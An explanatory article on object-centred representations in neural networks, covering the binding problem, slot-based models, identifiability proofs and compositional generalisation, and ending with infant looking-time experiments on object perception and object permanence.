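# Object-centred representations in learning agents and their support for symbolic reasoning

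## What an object-centred representation is

An object-centred representation describes a scene as a set of separate codes, one for each object. Each code holds only its own object's properties, such as colour, shape and position. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people keep track of the things around them. Computer scientists have spent roughly the last decade building neural networks that form such codes from images, from video, or from the experience of an agent moving about a simulated room. Much of this work rests on the hope that learning objects will help networks reason. Day, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction*, call objects the building block that supports "high-level concepts and symbolic reasoning". Researchers disagree about whether networks that have learned objects reason better.

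### One scene written three ways

A picture might show a red cube partly hiding a blue ball. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) used computer-made scenes of this kind at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue light, so a picture of this size takes 49,152 numbers. Together they record everything visible, but none of them stands for the cube as an object. If the camera moves slightly, many of the numbers change, although the cube and the ball are the same as before.

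A neural network can turn those pixels into a single vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the whole picture. The same numbers then encode the colours, shapes and positions of both the cube and the ball. Many current networks instead cut the image into small square patches and produce one vector per patch. A patch on the boundary between the cube and the ball contains some of each. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), the widely used vision network DINOv2 produced 256 patch vectors of 384 numbers each. Both forms are dense representations, meaning that they spread the scene over one large vector or many patches, with no separate unit for the cube or the ball.

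The same scene as a set of two object codes might look like this, with positions in metres from the viewer:

| Colour | Shape | To the right | Height | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | cube | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| blue | ball | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

An object-centred representation can be thought of as a table with one row per object, in which the order of the rows doesn't matter. In a neural network, each row would be a slot, a vector meant to hold the properties of one object. Locatello and colleagues gave their network seven slots of 64 numbers each for scenes with at most six objects, so 448 numbers had to represent the whole image.

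Training determines what the 64 numbers in a learned slot mean, so a researcher who wants to know whether they encode colour usually has to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the colour from the slot. All the slots share a layout, however. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this a common format and treat it as a requirement, because a comparison such as "the cube is nearer than the ball" only works if both slots represent distance in the same way. Slots are the simplest way to keep objects separate, but Greff and colleagues also survey networks in which units that represent features of the same object fire in synchrony.

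### Why a list of features is not enough

A list of the features in a picture, such as "red, blue, cube, ball", fits a blue cube and a red ball just as well as a red cube and a blue ball. The list omits the binding, which is the information about which features belong to the same object. Greff and colleagues give the example of a red apple and a green pear, which have the same list of colours and shapes as a green apple and a red pear. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of objects. Five objects with five different colours and five different shapes allow 120 pairings, all with the same list.

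*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a definition. Its feature code records, with a 1 or a 0, whether each feature occurs anywhere in the scene, and its object code does the same for each possible object. Two colours and two shapes give four possible objects. If their order is red cube, red ball, blue cube, blue ball, the example scene has the object code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the swapped scene has (0, 1, 1, 0). Both have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. Seven different sets of objects fit this feature code. If the scene is known to contain exactly two objects, two sets remain, and if these are equally likely, the missing information is one bit.

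Huang and colleagues then define the binding information in a representation *Z* as the mutual information between *Z* and the object code *O*:

*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before observing *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The definition doesn't involve slots, so a dense code can score well on it and a badly trained set of slots can score poorly.

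People make binding errors too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) cites the psychologist Anne Treisman's account of "illusory conjunctions", in which a viewer who has not attended to each item in turn may report a blue circle and a red square when shown a red circle and a blue square.

A well-known machine example is CLIP, a network that converts images and captions into vectors so that a picture and its caption end up close together. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave it pictures of simple solids, each with a correct caption and one in which the colours were swapped. CLIP picked the correct caption 56% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Probes trained on the image vector alone recovered the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy, compared with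 12% for chance, so the image vector did contain information about which colour belonged to which object, but the comparison with the caption vector failed to use it.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly a sum of object vectors, such as *v*(red cube) + *v*(blue ball). If each object's vector were exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, such as *v*(red) + *v*(cube), the total would be the same for a blue cube and a red ball, and the information about which colour belongs to which shape would be lost. To preserve this binding, part of an object's vector has to depend on the combination of colour and shape. Among the small networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, those that handled unseen combinations had learned to multiply features together as well as add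 them.

### Relations, variables and symbols

"In front of" is a relation between the cube and the ball, not a property of either one. The order matters, because in-front-of(cube, ball) is true of the picture and in-front-of(ball, cube) is false.

One rule about solid objects is that if X is in front of Y along the line of sight, X hides at least part of Y. X and Y are variables, empty places that any such object can fill. Putting the cube in the place of X is called variable binding. It joins an object to a role, whereas the binding discussed so far joins a colour to a shape. A symbol is a token that stands for something and can fill such a place without changing. Symbolic reasoning is inference by rules like this one, which apply to whatever fills the role, whether or not the system has encountered it before.

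Programmers wrote the symbols and rules of early AI programs by hand. Greff and colleagues want networks to learn something similar to symbols. They propose that the code for an object should be self-contained and recombinable, like a symbol, but made up of a pattern of learned numbers, so that similar objects have similar codes. They argue that networks should have such codes but report no measurements of a network that does.

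One way to test for the benefit of object-centred representations is to measure compositional generalisation, which means correct performance on new combinations of familiar parts or properties. Kapl and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on red cubes and blue spheres that must then handle a blue cube, a new pairing of a familiar colour and a familiar shape.

### Four abilities that go by one name

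The claim that a network "represents objects" can mean any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Segmentation divides the image by assigning every pixel to the cube, the ball or the background. A person could do the same with scissors, and the pieces of paper would have the right outlines but would not show which object was nearer.

Locating objects in 3D requires more, because a small ball close by and a large ball far away can cover exactly the same pixels. Locatello and colleagues trained a version of their network, this time with labels, to list the objects in a scene, and it recognised objects much better than it located them. Its average precision, a score for how many of the listed objects are right, was 94.3% when only size, colour, material and shape had to match. It fell to 10.8% when the position also had to be correct to within a quarter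 of a unit, in scenes about six units across.

Keeping an object's identity means treating it as the same object over time. If the ball rolls behind the cube and comes out on the other side, it is still the same ball, and it continued to exist while it was hidden. A system that segments each frame separately can represent the ball perfectly before and after without connecting the two representations. Appearance does not always help to connect them. Greff and colleagues mention the game in which a ball lies under one of three identical cups and somebody shuffles them, so the player must keep track of which cup is which.

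The remaining ability is to use the object as an argument in a rule, as when the cube replaces X above. A program can do this without vision if someone types in the list of objects, while a tracker may follow the ball perfectly but have no rule that can take it as an argument.

In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) review how researchers test such abilities. They divide the field somewhat differently, and include recognising what an object can be used for, but their criticism of existing benchmarks also applies here. These benchmarks can show that a system has an isolated ability, but not when its abilities fail to work together. They add that a modeller who gives an agent the output of one ability as a ready-made input to another has done the hard part for the agent.

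### Learning without labels

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with largely random weights. The network computes an output, and a program calculates an error from the difference between that output and a target. The program then uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many thousands of examples.

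In supervised learning the target comes from a label, such as the word "cube" or an outline that a person has drawn. In unsupervised learning the target comes from the data themselves. One method is reconstruction, in which the network encodes a picture into a few slots and redraws it from those slots alone. The error is the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixel values. If a pixel's red value should be 0.9 and comes out as 0.6, the squared difference is 0.09. The other method is prediction, in which the target is a later image. Day and colleagues' network receives two successive views of a scene and predicts the third. Representing objects helps with prediction because a rigid cube moves as one piece, so a few numbers for its position, speed and rotation account for the movement of every visible point on it.

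Neither error refers to objects. A network with a single large vector can reduce both, so the pressure to form separate codes has to come largely from the design, through the number of slots and whether each slot redraws only its own part of the image. Unsupervised training therefore still relies on assumptions. During training, Day and colleagues' network also received the observer's motion and the optical parameters of the camera. They argue that the copies of motor commands the brain sends to its sensory areas are a counterpart to the motion signal, but concede that giving the network the camera parameters is less natural.

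### Infants, and three questions

The comparison with infants comes from the theory of core knowledge, the hypothesis that babies have a few early, specialised systems of knowledge, one of which represents objects. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues for six such systems. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as an innate product of evolution and so leaves its development unexplained.

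If a network could acquire object codes from ordinary experience, it would at least show that one route to them by learning exists, though not that infants take it. Three questions follow:

- Can a learner acquire object-centred codes from experience of a 3D world, without labels?
- Do the codes it acquires match what infants know about objects, including objects out of sight?
- Do such codes make it easier to reason about new combinations of things and properties?

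Two results from 2026 differ on whether slots help with reasoning. Kapl and colleagues found that slots helped with unseen combinations when the amount or variety of training data, or computing power, was limited. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots and dense patch vectors to large pretrained language models, and the dense vectors did better on nearly every visual question answering test. Slots are thus one candidate for representing objects, and a network can fail to benefit from them.

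## Why separate objects should help reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists worked out the main argument for object-centred representations in a debate about language, and computer scientists later applied it to vision. It has four steps:

1. Anyone who can think of one arrangement of familiar things can usually think of the rearranged version too.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, which stay the same when they change places.
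3. In a visual scene the useful parts are objects, so a learner needs a separate code for each one.
4. A rule learned on these codes will then work in scenes that combine the objects in new ways.

### Sentences, thoughts and their parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their argument starts from what they call systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Somebody who had only memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Grammar explains why real speakers don't have such gaps, since both sentences put the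 same parts into the same pattern.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the point from sentences to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also share parts. They expect the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. This version of the argument is the closest to vision but also the least secure, because they only predict what experiments would find. They allow for exceptions such as the outline of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a single pattern without parts.

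A network that has a unit for each person in each role, such as "John as the one who acts", instead of building representations from parts, can't always distinguish who did what to whom. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates units for John and Bill as actors, for Mary and Sally as the people acted on, and for loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates exactly the same units. This is the same problem as with the red apple and the green pear. More specific units, such as "John as a hater of Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would need about as many of them as there are sentences.

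Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not, at the level of thought, a connectionist network, but concede that a network could implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that this attack depends on a false assumption, because connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. If Chater and Oaksford are right, the dispute is more about which parts networks need and how they could learn them than about whether networks can have parts.

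### From sentences to scenes

Greff and colleagues argue that the binding problem keeps neural networks from generalising as people do. They divide the problem into three parts: segregation (forming objects from raw input), representation (keeping the information about each object separate), and composition (using the objects in relations and inferences).

One of their examples involves all three. A first picture of a balance scale shows that a circle is heavier than a square, and a second shows that a star is heavier than the circle. A viewer can then predict that the scale will tip toward the star when the star is weighed against the square. To do this, the viewer has to pick out the shapes (segregation), keep what the pictures reveal about the circle separate from what they reveal about the star (representation), and apply "heavier than" to each pair and chain the results (composition).

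One argument for separate object codes is that an ordinary network has trouble however it assigns its units. If it describes all objects with the same units, it mixes up their features. If it learns different units for each object, the features stay separate, but the codes lose the common format needed to compare them. Slots avoid both problems because they are separate but processed by the same weights. Some kinds of slot have other problems: if each slot belongs to a category, the network cannot represent two cups at once, and if each belongs to a place in the image, an object changes slot when it moves.

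The dilemma is convincing for simple networks, but it doesn't show that slots are the only solution. The failures that Greff and colleagues cite as evidence also date from 2020 or earlier. For example, agents that had learned to play the video game Breakout failed when somebody shifted the paddle slightly.

### Counting the combinations

Representing each object separately could greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. Five shapes and five colours give 25 kinds of object, so a scene with four places, each holding one object, can take 25⁴ = 390,625 forms. Suppose the task is to count the cubes. A system that treats every scene as an undivided whole would have to learn 390,625 answers. A system with object codes can use the same function to score each object, 1 for a cube and 0 for anything else, and add up the scores. That function has only 25 possible inputs, and seven well-chosen scenes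 are enough to show all of them.

| What the learned function receives | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| The whole scene | 390,625 |
| An ordered pair of objects | 625 |
| One object | 25 |
| One colour or one shape | 10 |

A function that computes a relation, such as whether two objects have the same colour, must receive both objects (second row). There are 25² = 625 ordered pairs, still far fewer than the number of scenes.

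The saving depends on how the rest of the system uses the codes. If a large network takes all four slots as input at once, it need not treat them alike and could still learn a separate answer for every scene. The saving also requires a task that can be divided into questions about single objects or small groups.

The saving also doesn't extend to new combinations of properties within an object. Suppose the training scenes contain every kind of object except the blue cube. These scenes can still take 24⁴ = 331,776 forms, and a function that has learned the 24 kinds handles them all. The other 58,849 scenes, about 15% of the total, contain at least one blue cube. Separating the cube from its neighbours doesn't help with these, because the function has never received a blue cube as input. A code in which shape and colour vary independently would help, because the function could respond to the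 shape and ignore the colour. Greff and colleagues list this property, called disentanglement, as a separate requirement for object codes.

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, point out that earlier experiments had mostly tested new combinations of objects. They found that object-centred models could also handle new combinations of properties, with one important limitation. Slots may therefore help in practice even where the counting argument gives no reason to expect it. Kapl and colleagues tested this possibility with questions about unseen combinations.

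### When a learner can recover the objects

The counting example started from accurate object codes. A learner that has only pictures must find these codes, and many codes can explain the pictures equally well. For example, one slot might hold the sum of the horizontal positions of the cube and the ball, and another the difference. Together they determine both positions, so the network could redraw every picture perfectly, yet neither slot would describe a single object. Mathematicians call this a problem of identifiability.

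*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that two assumptions about how objects produce pictures are enough to rule out such mixtures. The paper models this process as an unknown function, the generator, that turns the true properties of each object into pixels.

The compositionality assumption is that each pixel depends on at most one object. That object may change from scene to scene as things move.

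Irreducibility is the assumption that an object does not divide into independent pieces. Brady and colleagues define this precisely using the rank of a matrix, which here is the number of independent ways a group of pixels can change when the object's properties change slightly. For example, if a patterned cube can move sideways and up or down, the pixels of its left half can change in two independent ways, and so can those of its right half. Because the halves move together, the whole cube also has only two. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the halves depend on each other and count as one object. Two balls that move this way independently of each other have 2 + 2 = 4 ways of changing, so they count as two objects.

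Given both assumptions, a network recovers the true objects if it reconstructs every scene exactly and each pixel it draws depends on only one slot. The order of the slots may differ from the true order, and each slot may express its object's properties in its own units. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one slot covered pixels from both the cube and the ball. The slots together have just enough numbers to describe the scene. If this slot held all the information behind those pixels, too few numbers would remain to describe everything else. If some of that information were in another slot, a pixel would depend on two slots, which the conditions forbid.

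The theorem does not require labels, nor does it require objects to be statistically independent. This matters because separate objects often appear together, as cups and tables do. To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues trained 180 small networks on artificial data, and those that closely met both conditions recovered the true slots. Three existing object-centred models followed the same trend on pictures of simple shapes. But their slots were larger than the theorem permits and also held some information about other objects.

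### From familiar scenes to new ones

The 2023 theorem applies when training can include every combination of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement. In its setting, a learner might see red squares in some pictures and blue triangles in others, but never both in the same picture. Training must still include every possible state of each object, just as the counting example needed all 25 kinds.

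Their networks are autoencoders, which learn by reconstruction: an encoder produces the slots and a decoder redraws the picture. The decoder has to be additive, which means that it draws a separate picture from each slot and adds the pictures together, pixel by pixel. For two slots *z*₁ and *z*₂ this gives

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *φ*₁(*z*₁) + *φ*₂(*z*₂)

where *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are the functions that draw the separate pictures.

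Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, illustrate the benefit with two balls that are never both high up during training. If the decoder is additive, the familiar pictures determine the missing one:

*f*(high, high) = *f*(high, low) + *f*(low, high) − *f*(low, low)

This solves the problem for the decoder, but the encoder has not been trained on the new picture and may still produce the wrong slots for it. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a training step that combines slots from two familiar pictures in a new way, draws the result with the decoder, and passes the drawing to the encoder. The difference between the encoder's slots and the slots given to the decoder counts as an error. If this error and the ordinary reconstruction error both fall to zero, and the assumptions about pixels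 and objects hold, the network provably recovers the objects in every new combination.

They also measured how far Slot Attention, the network of Locatello and colleagues, falls short of this ideal. The test pictures contained two shapes that never overlapped, on a black background. On familiar combinations every version scored 0.99 out of 1, both for how well the slots predicted the true properties and for how well the network redrew the picture. The scores for new combinations were lower:

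| Version of the network | Properties in slots | Redrawn picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| And with training on shuffled slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| And with fixed instead of random starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Slots alone did not give full generalisation, even in a world of two shapes that never touched. The additive decoder on its own made little difference. Most of the gain in the slots came from training the encoder on new combinations, which is closer to extra training than to an automatic benefit of having slots.

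### Where the guarantee fails

An additive decoder produces the wrong colours where one object hides another. Suppose a red cube with pixel values (0.9, 0, 0) stands in front of a blue ball with values (0, 0, 0.9). Where they overlap, the decoder produces (0.9, 0, 0.9), which is purple, instead of red. The overlap would be red only if the ball's picture were blank at the pixels the cube covers, but the decoder draws the ball without information about the cube.

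Most practical models use masks, which make the slots compete for each pixel. As Lachapelle and colleagues note, a decoder with such masks is no longer additive, so their proof for additive decoders does not cover it. Brady and colleagues' 2023 theorem assumes that each pixel belongs to only one object, which fails for reflections, translucent objects and the borders where one object covers another. Identical objects cause a different problem, because swapping them leaves the picture unchanged and no learner could tell which slot should hold which.

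Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, tried to widen the guarantee. Their principle is that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. A car can change position without altering the street, but its front half cannot move away from its back half without destroying the car. They grade interactions by order:

- **Order 0:** two objects never affect the same pixel.
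- **Order 1:** they may affect the same pixel, but the effect of one doesn't depend on the other, so the effects add up.
- **Order 2:** the effect of one may depend on the other, through terms such as *c* · *x* · *y*, where *x* is a property of one object, *y* a property of the other, and *c* a constant.

A learner can recover the objects and generalise to new combinations if interactions between objects stay within one of these orders, interactions inside each object are more complex, and some further technical conditions hold. This is possible because simple formulas extrapolate. A learner that knows such a term for a small range of *x* and *y* knows it for all values. Brady and colleagues proved the result for orders 0, 1 and 2 and conjecture that it holds for higher orders.

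Even order-2 interactions do not cover ordinary occlusion. A pixel switches abruptly from blue to red when the edge of the cube crosses it, and multiplying two properties cannot produce that jump. The accompanying experiments tested whether the network separated objects; tests of new combinations were left to later work. A network trained to limit interactions drew the reflection of one object in another, which a decoder that draws each slot separately could not do.

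All these guarantees depend on the decoder, but many of today's best vision models have only an encoder. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) concludes from a mathematical comparison that the constraints an encoder would need are far more complex than those for a decoder, and generally infeasible to build in. In experiments on artificial images, models without a decoder often failed on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. On this account, representing objects separately reduces the data a model needs, and a model with enough data may not need the built-in structure.

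### Do people have sentence-like object codes?

In psychology, an object file is a temporary record that the visual system keeps of one object and updates as the object moves or changes. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, include object perception in their evidence for a language of thought, a mental format with sentence-like structure. If people's object files have this structure, the argument from systematicity would apply to vision directly, without relying on language.

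They look for six properties: separate parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates that apply to a subject, logical operators such as "not", usefulness for automatic inference, and abstract content. A sentence has separate parts, so one can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep "pink", whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape. A sentence-like object file could therefore lose an object's shape and keep its colour. It could also record that something is a bottle without recording any particular bottle shape.

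Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six properties will tend to occur together, but they don't require a format to have all of them, so the hypothesis is hard to refute with any one experiment. One of the two main replies from critics is that object representations in perception resemble images or maps. As the philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued, maps also combine reusable parts in new ways, so evidence that perceptual representations have such parts doesn't by itself favour a sentence-like format. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept this, and so rely on the whole cluster of properties.

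The other reply comes from deep learning. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues quote three of its pioneers, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who wrote in 2015 that the success of neural networks "raises serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbols and rules. A machine that succeeds without sentence-like codes shows that the task doesn't require them, but people may still use them.

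Even if adults do have sentence-like object files, slots have only part of that structure. Slots keep objects separate from each other, but training may mix an object's colour and shape across all the numbers in its slot. The example of the missing blue cube showed the same problem.

### Roles and fillers without slots

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to keep objects distinct without giving each its own set of units. His method, the tensor product, represents each object by a vector called a filler and its place in the scene by another vector called a role. The network multiplies every number in the role by every number in the filler to produce a grid of numbers for each object, then adds the grids together.

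Let the four numbers in a filler stand for red, blue, cube and ball. A red cube is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue ball is (0, 1, 0, 1). Let the role "in front" be (1, 1) and the role "behind" be (1, −1). With the cube in front, the two grids are:

- red cube in front: (1, 0, 1, 0) in the top row and (1, 0, 1, 0) in the bottom row
- blue ball behind: (0, 1, 0, 1) in the top row and (0, −1, 0, −1) in the bottom row

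The first line of the table below gives their sum. The other lines give the result for two rearranged scenes.

| In front | Behind | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| blue ball | red cube | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| blue cube | red ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

The top row is the ambiguous list of features, which is the same in all three scenes, so only the bottom row distinguishes them. To find the object in front, the network adds the two rows and halves the result, which for the first scene gives (1, 0, 1, 0), the red cube. Subtracting the bottom row from the top and halving gives (0, 1, 0, 1), the blue ball. The network can therefore recover both objects exactly, even though neither has its own row.

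Greff and colleagues point out that slots are a special case of the general method. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the top row holds only the object in front and the bottom row only the one behind. The general method can recover objects exactly only if the roles are linearly independent, meaning no role is a weighted sum of the others, so roles of two numbers can keep only two objects apart. The network also has to do extra arithmetic before it can use an object.

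Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products do not preserve the identity of the original elements, so the roles and fillers are no longer independent. The code for the red cube indeed appears nowhere in the grid. This is a problem for explaining thought by parts that are literally present in every thought, but a simple, fixed operation that recovers the parts is enough for a system that only has to answer correctly. The third step of the argument should therefore be that a learner needs object codes it can separate when it uses them, whether or not it stores them separately. Researchers have since found forms of binding inside transformers, a kind of network without dedicated slots for objects.

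### Relations may matter more than objects

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* that the main benefit comes instead from separating the pattern among objects from what the objects look like. Dog, cat, dog has the same pattern as plane, car, plane, which they write as ABA. A network that ties this pattern to the appearance of dogs and cats could learn it from animals and fail on vehicles, even with a perfect code for each object.

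Their remedy is to pass only the relations between objects to the part of the network that reasons. For objects *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, that part receives *r*(*x*₁, *x*₂), *r*(*x*₁, *x*₃) and *r*(*x*₂, *x*₃). If *r* is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", both of the sequences above become (0, 1, 0), so a rule learned on animals applies to vehicles without further training. In practice, the network compares two object vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products, which gives a graded measure of similarity.

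One network of this type, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, has a memory with two columns. One holds the codes of the objects it has received, and the other holds abstract codes that act as roles. When a new object arrives, the network compares it with the stored objects and retrieves the roles of those that resemble it. It passes only the roles to the part that reasons.

Webb and colleagues tested networks on a set of 100 objects, training them on as few as five and testing them only on the other 95. Five objects allow 20 ABA sequences, while 95 allow 8,930. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network generalised well, but the competing networks, including a transformer, did not. When training included all the objects, most of the competitors also did well. The task presented the objects one at a time, so the competitors already had separate objects. They failed because they lacked a barrier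 between what the objects looked like and the rule.

Large-scale training may also make up for the lack of a bottleneck. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that large language models can solve various analogy problems as well as college students, though only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They present the bottleneck mainly as a way to learn from few examples, and the network with two memory columns needed as few as four.

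The bottleneck still needs object codes, because it compares separate objects, and in a cluttered picture the system must first find them. It also discards information. The pattern (0, 1, 0) is enough to recognise ABA but not to report the colour of the middle object, so a system that must answer both kinds of question needs another way to access the properties of single objects.

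## Infants' knowledge of objects

Infants can't describe what they see, so psychologists infer what they perceive and expect from how long they look at things. These experiments suggest that by four or five months infants divide a scene into objects and expect an object to continue existing when something hides it. If so, a learner can represent objects before it has language. Psychologists still disagree about how much they can conclude from looking times and about where the knowledge comes from.

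### Habituation and violation of expectation

Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, a decline psychologists call habituation. They usually look longer again when a new display appears, especially if it is very different from the old one. An experimenter can therefore repeat one display until the infant loses interest and then present two others. If the infant looks longer at one of them, that one presumably seems more different from the original.

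In a typical procedure, each trial ends when the infant looks away for two seconds, and trials are repeated until looking time has fallen by half. For example, if an infant looks for 20, 15 and 10 seconds on the first three trials, 45 seconds in all, the trials continue until three in a row total 22.5 seconds or less. Observers time the looking by watching the infant through peepholes, and they cannot see the display.

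Violation-of-expectation experiments compare how long infants look at an impossible event and at a matched possible one. Researchers interpret longer looking at the impossible event as surprise, and surprise as evidence that the infant expected something else. Both inferences can be wrong, because an infant may prefer an event that has more movement or is newer or more familiar. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on the control groups. Researchers have since devised similar tests for neural networks such as PLATO and V-JEPA 2.

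### A rod behind a block

Adults who see the two ends of a rod sticking out from behind a block perceive one rod. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested whether four-month-olds do too. Their rod was 53 cm long and slid from side to side behind a block that always hid its middle. After habituation, they took the block away and showed the infants a complete rod and a broken one with a 10 cm gap where the block had been.

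The broken rod matches what the infants had seen, so if infants perceive only visible surfaces, the broken rod should look familiar and the complete rod should look new. The table gives the increase in looking time, in seconds, from the last habituation trial to the first showing of each test rod. Each row is a separate group of 16 infants.

| Display during habituation | Complete rod | Broken rod |
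|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top of rod moving, bottom still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still complete rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Still broken rod in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants who had watched a rod move behind a block treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new, so they seem to have perceived a single rod. For half of them, the object behind the block was two separate pieces, lined up and moving together. The effect was large but brief, with no reliable difference the second time the two test rods were shown.

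When the rod behind the block stood still, infants showed no preference between a complete rod and a broken one, although the rod's visible ends had the same colour and lined up. In another experiment, infants did look longer at a broken rod whose gap was larger than the block, so that parts they had seen before were missing, which shows that they had not simply ignored the rod. Kellman and Spelke compare the infants' impression of the hidden middle to an adult's impression of the space behind their own head, which continues in no particular way.

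### Colour and shape

Early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists held that perception automatically groups surfaces into the simplest and most uniform shapes. The stationary rod result is evidence against this account for young infants. In *Gestalt relations and object perception*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) tested the account with objects that were fully in view. They stacked foam discs into forms about 17 cm high. Some forms had one colour and a simple outline. Others changed colour and shape abruptly halfway up, and adults judged these to be two objects. A hand then lifted the top, and either the whole form rose or only its upper half did.

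If infants perceive the two-coloured form as two objects, they should not be surprised when the halves separate. The next table shows the share of looking time infants spent on the outcome with separated halves. The baseline infants saw the outcomes without the earlier display or the lifting.

| Age | Group | One colour | Two colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (48 infants) | Saw the lifting | 0.51 | 0.58 |
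| 3 months | Baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 5 and 9 months (96 infants) | Saw the lifting | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 5 and 9 months | Baseline | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Three-month-olds looked for an average of 50 seconds when the two-coloured form broke apart and 36 seconds when it rose whole. They apparently took the form to be one object despite its colours. Colour and shape had a small effect among the older infants, but it was reliable only when Spelke and colleagues pooled the two ages. The older infants also showed little sign of surprise at any break-up, since even for the one-coloured form their preference for the break-up barely exceeded the baseline.

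Alignment may matter more to infants' perception of objects than Kellman and Spelke's findings suggest. They found that when two ends visible on either side of a block moved together, four-month-olds perceived one object, even if the ends differed in colour and did not line up. In later experiments, infants of the same age treated the ends as separate objects if their edges would not have met behind the block, even though the ends moved together.

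### A screen that passes through a box

Seeing a rod as whole while its ends are visible is easier than keeping track of a fully hidden object. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists, until about nine months. Before then, babies who see a cloth cover a toy don't lift the cloth to get it, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys.

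In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised a test that required no reaching. Infants first habituated to a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, from lying flat toward them to flat away from them. The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box still in place. A one-way mirror produced the illusion by switching the infant's view to an identical stage with no box.

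The infants had already tired of watching the screen make its full swing, so an infant who forgot the box should prefer the new, shorter swing, while one who remembered it should find the full swing surprising and look at it longer. The 21 infants, aged five months on average, looked longer at the full swing (*p* = 0.0004, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about four times in 10,000). In a control experiment, the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, and the 22 infants showed no overall preference.

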